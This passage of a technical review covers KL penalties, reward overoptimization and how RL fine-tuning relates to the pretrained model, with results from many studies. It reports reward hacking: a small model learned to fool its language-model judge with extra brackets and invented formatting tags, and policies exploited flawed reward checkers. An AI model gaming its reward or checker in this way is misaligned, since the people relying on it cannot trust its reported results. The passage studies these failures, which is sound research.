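The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

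In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would have, because the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. They observed that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small budget, and Cohen and colleagues later proved this in an idealized setting.

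Ordinary noise cannot explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would add half a point of gold reward on average, so the curve would never turn down. Something about high-scoring outputs must make them worse. Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that optimization amplifies simple behaviours that the imitator has not ruled out.

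*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as response length. A tight budget may therefore limit how much a model changes while favouring the crudest changes. Correcting the objective for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

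### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward, even if the pretrained model imitates people perfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

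The proof relies on moving a little probability to the far end of the error distribution. Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs raises its average reward by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it produces errors above a million in one output per 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so its true utility has hardly changed. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an average gain of 10 points would require 50 nats.

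Under slightly stronger assumptions, keeping only the outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold leads to the same problem as penalizing KL divergence. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, reducing the KL penalty makes the true utility grow without bound.

Real reward models look light-tailed so far. The researchers tested two open ones, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a chat model, the larger one's scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, so others may raise the reward more for the same divergence.

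This leaves Gao and colleagues' curves unexplained, because independent light-tailed errors should not cause a decline. The researchers suspect that errors and utility depend on each other, so that whatever produces a large error also makes a response worse. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but clipping an unbounded reward can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. A bounded reward also does not protect against the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, since their theorem and experiment both use scores between 0 and 1.

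### Later tests

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and M human comparisons provide information about some of them. The gain over the reference model can then be at most

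σ·√( 2·min( KL budget, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. A hundred times more comparisons would therefore justify about 4.6 extra nats.

The experiment tested the prediction on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), much more slowly than M or √M. But log M fit nearly as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. It also only selected or reweighted samples from the reference model, up to 8,192 per prompt, so it could not reveal behaviours too rare to appear in those samples.

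A penalty can still make a large difference in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in some runs, and a small language model judged them in others. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained model actually solved.

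| Training method | Program checks answers | Language model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge nearly destroyed the model's ability. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to fool its judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but gradient regularization worked better. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the reward. The method assumes that narrow peaks in reward are often errors. Ackermann and colleagues caution that their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and that the method might favour an error with a broad peak.

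According to the posterior formula, repeatedly resetting the reference to the current model should lead to the same optimum as lowering β. In a test on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no value of β did as well. The formula correctly describes the optimum, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

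Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a network small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. The network answered 64 multiplication problems, and a faulty checker accepted both the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. According to the posterior formula, a KL penalty should leave the ratio of these two answers' probabilities unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer had, on average, 12.8% of the two answers' combined probability.

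When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. Each such answer was rejected on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems shared the same weights, training on those 63 made the answer less likely everywhere. Adding a penalty with β = 0.3 restored the original share but cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, training could strongly amplify it, depending on the learning rate. In that case, the pretrained proportions were better than the trained ones. Li and colleagues conclude that "KL is not a free defense", because it also preserves the pretrained model's mistakes. Their network has about 100,000 parameters, and they have not tested the effect on a real language model.

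### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the imitator. They take the new imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its predictors, so an action gets some probability if any predictor gives it some. The new imitator is pessimistic and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any plausible predictor gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

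To decide which predictors are serious, it ranks them by weight. It keeps a predictor if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an α of 0.2, it keeps the first two. The third would need a weight of 0.2. Suppose the two that remain make these predictions:

| Action | First predictor | Second predictor | Pessimistic imitator |
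|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | 0.2 |

The minimum gives the button zero probability, whereas an average would give it a small probability that an optimizer could amplify. Taking the minimum also means that adding a predictor to the set can only lower the imitator's probabilities, so the twins in the theorem can no longer raise them.

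If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the person, which the ordinary penalty does not guarantee. The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the model's initial weight.

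The imitator needs a person to answer its questions. Its probability of asking, cubed and summed over all time steps, is finite, so the questions become rarer. In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

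A realistic version would be much harder. A model of a human being would need a very long program, so its initial weight would be tiny and α would have to be smaller still. The imitator would then have to consider a vast number of predictors, which would often disagree. If that stopped it from acting in too many situations, there might be no useful policy within the budget. Cohen and colleagues also accept that restricting a system to what people might do could limit how far it surpasses them.

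Nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Models that share a corpus and an architecture could extrapolate to a new situation in the same wrong way, and the system would not ask for help because the models agreed.

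## What keeps reinforcement learning near the pretrained model without a penalty

The theorems about KL penalties apply only when training includes one, and many developers no longer use one for reasoning models and agents. Lambert gives several examples from 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's group tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty coefficient β to zero.

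The remaining limits apply to each update and do not keep the model near π0 over a long run. For example, an agent's session can last more than 20 turns, and by the time it ends the model in training may differ from the version that wrote the responses. Several recipes therefore exclude tokens whose probabilities under the two versions differ too much.

When β is zero, the objective is the average reward, and every policy that always earns the top score is optimal, as in the "Paris" example. The posterior formula requires a positive β, so it doesn't determine which of these policies training reaches. That depends on the training algorithm and on where training starts.

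### Reweighting what the model already writes

Most RLVR uses policy-gradient algorithms, which change the weights in the direction

average over responses y sampled from π of A(y) · ∇log π(y).

The gradient ∇log π(y) is the change to the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. The advantage A(y) measures how much better y did than other responses to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A response that the model never writes contributes nothing to the update, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever is in the dataset, however unlikely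 the model was to write it.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this difference keeps reinforcement learning close to its starting point. Suppose a model gives one correct answer, A, 20% of the time, another correct answer, B, 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a policy that gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. Of all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, log(1/0.3) or 1.2 nats. The divergence would be 1.6 nats for a policy that always gives A and 2.3 for one that always gives B.

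A policy-gradient step moves the network toward this filtered distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as repeatedly filtering the current model's answers and fitting the network to the ones that pass. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0), even though the objective has no penalty. If the network can represent every distribution, that policy is the pretrained model conditioned on a correct answer. The posterior formula approaches the same distribution as β goes to zero, so the pretrained model is still exactly a prior in this ideal case.

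The proof requires the available policies to form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that neural networks do not generally belong to, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires each fit to be nearly exact, whereas ordinary training takes small gradient steps. The second requirement matters even in the example with A and B. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each answer (treating all wrong answers as one) and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for each score is then proportional to the answer's current probability times its advantage, so A's score at first rises twice as fast as B's. By the time 99% of answers are correct, A is about 14 times as likely as B, instead of twice as likely. The KL divergence is 1.35 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.14 for that accuracy.

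In this example, training without a penalty stays fairly close to the pretrained model but exaggerates its preferences, which reduces the variety of its answers. The strength of the prior now depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how many responses the model samples, rather than on a single setting, and a longer run can keep weakening it.

### Forgetting and distance

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to test whether reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some models by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by SFT on the same prompts, using correct solutions from stronger models for mathematics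 and chemistry. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline on the unrelated benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers, showed the same pattern.

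To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. In ParityMNIST, a network sees a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. They first trained a small network on this task and on recognizing clothes, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothes. During pretraining, the label for an even digit was equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so a network that learned this perfectly would already satisfy the new task. In one of the SFT datasets, every even digit was labeled 0. Fitting those labels would move such a network by log 5, or 1.6 nats, without making it more accurate.

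In the small network, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence on the new task fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). A similar curve for the language models had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the labels that would make the small network fully accurate with the least possible KL divergence. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

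KL(π0‖π), which averages over the original model's answers, predicted forgetting best, while the convergence proof concerns KL(π‖π0). In ParityMNIST, KL(π‖π0) predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved were much worse predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on one task should damage performance on another.

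*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a small KL penalty by default (β = 0.05). The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
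|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's group comparison learned less but forgot about as little, so the calculation of advantages did not explain the low forgetting either. They conclude that the main cause is on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion from different experiments. On-policy training caused less forgetting even when it used only correct answers, and adding wrong answers to offline training did not reduce forgetting.

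One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the target distribution matters. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. These responses came from the original model's distribution conditioned on being correct, which has the least KL divergence from that model of any distribution that is always correct. The models still forgot a great deal. After training on general knowledge, a 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO, and its estimated KL divergence was 39, compared with 4. A likely reason is that a few fixed responses represent the distribution poorly, and repeated training on them makes the model more likely to reproduce those particular texts. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts prevented most of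 the forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between forgetting and divergence. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation was 0.52 (a linear R² of about 0.27). Training the same Llama on data from a stronger model produced a larger divergence than training it on its own responses (48 compared with 39) but less forgetting (28.9 points compared with 34.6). Pooling the tasks probably weakened the correlation, since the divergences on arithmetic puzzles were often more than ten times those on the other tasks. Even so, KL divergence on the new task is an imperfect guide to how much a model has forgotten.

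They explain the advantage of on-policy data with a simulation in which the model is either one bell curve or two. With one curve, reinforcement learning forgot more than SFT. Moving the curve to a new task removed 70% of its overlap with the old one under reinforcement learning and 64% under SFT. We might expect this result because reinforcement learning with a penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), which tolerates dropping some of the target's answers. With two curves, one for old knowledge and one near the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first largely in place, while SFT took probability from the old curve and reduced its overlap by 12 points. A language model has many separate abilities, so the version with two curves is arguably closer to reality. But reinforcement learning also caused forgetting in that version when the new task was far enough from both curves.

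### What coverage costs

How soon a model writes a good response that it can learn from depends on *coverage*, which is how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over all responses y.

A large coefficient C means poor coverage. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the rare answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.84, so C is 84. At β = 1, C is 6. Without a penalty, we can use the pretrained model conditioned on a correct answer as the target. If the pretrained model is correct with probability p, C is 1/p, the average number of attempts it takes to produce a correct answer.

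Learning from rewards has two costs, generating responses and scoring them. Scoring can be the more expensive when it needs a person or a long computation. With common online methods, the model generates responses and has all of them scored, so in bad cases both costs grow with C. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can avoid this growth in scoring but not in generation. In their setting, with rewards that differ by at most 1, any algorithm that scores fewer than an eighth of all possible responses may have to generate at least

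constant × min( C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) )

of them, where d is the number of adjustable parameters.

In the proof, the algorithm must find one high-reward response that the starting model almost never generates. It could change the parameters and sample from the resulting model, but this makes the response likely only if the change points almost exactly toward it. Guessing that direction takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about C draws.

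Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many responses from the reference model but obtains a score for a response only when it differs enough from those already scored. The number of scores therefore does not depend on C, although the amount of generation still does. They also prove, under a common assumption in complexity theory, that algorithms that explore only by sampling from the policies they train cannot always keep both the number of scores and the running time low.

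These theorems cover a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer, and their objective includes a KL penalty. But the basic difficulty also appears in ordinary GRPO. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that if every response in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so they provide no learning signal.

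Coverage can be much better for parts of a solution than for the whole. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts, but it needs only two attempts on average to get any one step right. Foster and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can restart from partly finished responses, and a suitable autoregressive model can represent the best policy, the computation it needs can depend on coverage of individual steps rather than whole responses. The limit of about C draws therefore applies to algorithms that explore with whole responses.

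### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Because coverage matters, RLVR may only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. For mathematics they started from raw pretrained models, but for code and images they started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

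The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before training, a model solves A in 20% of attempts and B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

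Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. On harder competition problems, it did so for five of the six clear cases. They also conclude that the trained models' solutions were already in the starting models' distributions, based on the probabilities that the starting models gave to those solutions. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions let models solve problems they could not solve before.

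Yue and colleagues describe the trained models' abilities as "bounded by the base model". Read strictly, this would mean that reinforcement learning cannot leave the support of the pretrained distribution, the set of responses with a probability above zero. Exact reweighting does obey this limit, but the limit rules out almost nothing because language models never output an exact zero. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Real training also differs from exact reweighting because all prompts share the same weights, so rewards on one problem can raise the probability of a never-sampled answer to another.

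Pass@k more directly tests the weaker claim that RLVR rarely makes very improbable solutions common within a realistic budget. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256 samples, so failure to solve a problem in 256 samples shows only that the model is unlikely to solve it in that many tries.

Yue and colleagues' results support the weaker claim for the training runs they examined, and some later experiments also support it. Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Standard RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In a different procedure, they used 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of each model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points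 over the starting models. The teacher supplied reasoning that the model was not finding by itself, so the gain fits the theory of coverage but does not show what reward alone can do.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared training on rewards with training on demonstrations, using the same tasks. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to diagnose faults in simulated AI training jobs, and a program scored its answers, giving partial credit. They used no KL penalty. The model's average score on a hard set of tasks was 0.309 before training, 0.325 after 60 steps of GRPO and 0.828 after SFT on 1,200 correct solutions. Adding GRPO after SFT raised it to 0.830.

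This may be partly because the errors left after SFT were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model had not mastered, three separate attempts received the same score, and GRPO cannot learn from a group of identical scores. But the study used one small model, one random seed, a short run and perfect demonstrations, and Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to that scale.

Supporters of reinforcement learning mainly reply that such runs are too short. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, work on prolonged training, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. This is compatible with the theory of coverage, because a longer run produces more samples, and progress on easier problems can make solutions to harder ones more likely.

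The algorithm matters too. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) began training by lowering the probability of wrong answers, leaving the question out of the update, and then switched to ordinary GRPO. Their models had higher pass@k than models trained with GRPO throughout, so some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may come from particular training methods rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models in all these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026, and the 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

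Reinforcement learning could also combine old skills into new ones, which would make both sides partly right. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, each step has a 50% chance of success, so the model completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model will complete it 36% of the time. The model has not learned any new kind of step, and the full solution was always in its support, but for a user it has gained an ability that no practical amount of sampling would have revealed.

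Pass@k on ordinary benchmarks measures only whether the model solves the whole problem, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills it already had. A direct test would take skills that the pretrained model has been shown to have, train the model on them with reinforcement learning, and then test it on combinations that appear in neither its pretraining text nor its reinforcement-learning problems. If the model became reliable on those combinations, pretraining would have supplied the skills, and reinforcement learning the ability to use them together.

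## Whether the prior lies in the outputs or in the weights

Under the posterior formula, two starting models that assign the same probabilities to every response have the same target, even if their weights differ. Nobody can write down all those probabilities for a real model, so researchers summarize them, for instance by counting how many answers use a certain format or are correct. These summaries often fail to predict what reinforcement learning will do. Either they leave out too much of the output distribution, or the weights hold something the outputs don't reveal.

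### One format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own language models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what text each model had learned from. Each corpus combined general mathematical text with one or more sets of solved problems, each in a format that a program can recognize. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each solved by a short Python function. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million, with solutions written as code between special tags. OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million, with solutions in ordinary prose. They then trained the models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, mostly with PPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

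Before reinforcement learning, the models answered in a mixture of formats. Training soon made one format dominant, often within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose fastest during this shift. The table shows which format became dominant.

| Solved problems in the corpus | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, and tagged code four times over | Functions | Tagged code |
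| Functions and prose | Functions | Prose |
| Functions, tagged code and prose | Functions | Prose |

Models of different sizes learned from the same text but converged on different formats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger models can reason correctly in prose, while the smaller ones depend on simple, regular code.

The starting mixture did not determine which format won. The smaller model in the first row began with 62% of its answers in tagged code and 28% as functions, and it converged on functions. The researchers pretrained another model of that size with eight copies of the tagged code instead of four. Its starting mixture was similar and its functions were more accurate than its tagged code, yet it converged on tagged code. It finished less accurate than the first model and got worse late in training. GRPO produced the same two outcomes. Zhao and colleagues regard the second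 outcome as a failure of reinforcement learning, since in most of their runs the format with the highest starting accuracy won.

### What exact conditioning would have kept

Zhao and colleagues do not compare these results with the posterior formula, but the calculation is short. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a very small β, the target is the starting model's distribution over correct answers. Each format's share of the target is then proportional to

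starting share × starting accuracy.

If functions and tagged code were equally accurate, their starting shares of 28% and 62% would become 31% and 69%. The share of functions would be 47% if they were twice as accurate as tagged code, and 82% if they were ten times as accurate. Functions would have to be more than 200 times as accurate to reach 99%.

Accuracy also varies between problems, so a calculation from averages is only approximate. If only functions ever solve a problem, the model should end up using only functions on it. If both formats sometimes solve it, both should remain in use, and if neither does, the reward favours neither. The model would converge almost entirely on one format only if the other failed on almost every problem.

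The billion-parameter model trained on all three sets departs further from the formula. Before reinforcement learning, prose was its least common format and was less accurate than functions. On these averages, the posterior gives functions a larger share than prose, but reinforcement learning made prose dominant.

Part of the explanation may be that the network cannot represent the target. The posterior contains only correct answers, and a small network cannot answer every question correctly in any format. Suppose training could bring it to 60% accuracy with functions and 59% with tagged code. Its best available policy then multiplies each format's starting share by exp(accuracy/β), other things being equal. At β = 0.001, the usual setting in these experiments, the one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the share of functions rises from 28% to 99.99%. At β = 0.01, the lead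 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and the share rises to 55%.

This would explain why the smaller model trained on all three sets kept some prose at β = 0.01 but almost none at 0.001, even though the exact target is practically the same at both values. Accuracy was similar at both, and removing the penalty gave much the same results as β = 0.001. On this explanation, the outcome depends on the accuracy a network can *attain* in each format, which may not be apparent from its starting outputs.

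But limited capacity does not explain why a model would converge on its less accurate format and finish with lower accuracy. That run probably did not reach the best policy available to the network. On-policy training can amplify a format's early lead, because the more often the model samples a format, the more it trains on it. The algorithm mattered in other runs too. Under GRPO, the model trained on all three sets converged on functions even at β = 0.01. At the lower setting, it first moved toward prose and then switched to functions, with a temporary drop in accuracy.

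Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which stayed closer to the formula. They sampled 64 answers to each problem, removed duplicates and wrong answers, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. In later rounds, they sampled from the improved model but always restarted fine-tuning from the original. The mixture shifted only mildly toward functions, roughly as expected from conditioning. Expert iteration also produced weaker models. One model that reached 60% accuracy under PPO stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Zhao and colleagues think the repeated restarts preserved the mixture, which suggests that it collapses under PPO largely because each update builds on the last.

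The same narrowing occurred within a single format. Before reinforcement learning, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM used two kinds of quotation marks around the copy of the question in its code. By the end, it almost always used one kind. Python runs the code the same way with either, so the proportions should have changed only if one kind happened to accompany correct solutions more often.

### Rewards from a coin toss

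A reward that carries no information is a harder test of the formula. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, a family of language models for mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose sharply. Llama models did not benefit in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and found the same contrast.

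Since a coin toss has the same average reward for every response, the posterior target is simply the starting model. Other theory also predicts no learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, describe a quantity that scales the useful signal:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

A checker that reverses 40% of its verdicts has J = 0.2, so training should still work, but slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. A checker that reverses half its verdicts is equivalent to a coin toss and has J = 0, so the theory predicts aimless drift. In the same experiment, reversing half the rewards prevented learning.

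Shao and colleagues proposed that the training algorithm itself supplied a signal. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, typically 20%. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 85% can never reach it, because its limit would be 102%. Random rewards could therefore gradually strengthen whatever the model already tended to write, which for a Qwen model might be a useful way of solving problems.

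Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether the gains from random rewards require clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such rewards with and without it. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the unclipped part. Its main effect was to make the model's outputs more uniform, whereas they became more varied without it. This is strong evidence that the gains do not require clipping.

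Wu and colleagues blame contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining text. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rates fell to 0% and 2%. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining text. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Some of Qwen's apparent improvement on MATH-500 was also recovery, because the chat format used in training had lowered its initial score.

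In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, it predicted MATH-500 answers with increasing confidence but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. They traced the retrieval of these answers to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular units. They found no such mechanism in Llama. On the newer benchmark, Qwen improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this smaller gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

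Contamination explains the large gains on MATH-500 well, but other models also improved. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before training without clipping became unstable. A smaller Qwen model gained much less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's strength matters more than contamination. But they also report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher, so the comparison is stronger evidence against an explanation specific to Qwen than against memorization.

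One explanation for why model strength matters is based on counting misdirected rewards. In a group of G responses, of which c are correct, the correct responses lose an average of c(G − c)/G units of credit when rewards are random. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 units when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, this loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so the average signal from random rewards is zero for both weak and strong models. The argument explains why a strong model has less to lose, but not why it would improve.

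### Equal scores, unequal results

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated the puzzle in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by varying the starting model. They used publicly released checkpoints, or saved versions, from throughout the training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorized answers. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

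| Training before the experiment | Score before | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens (end of main pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
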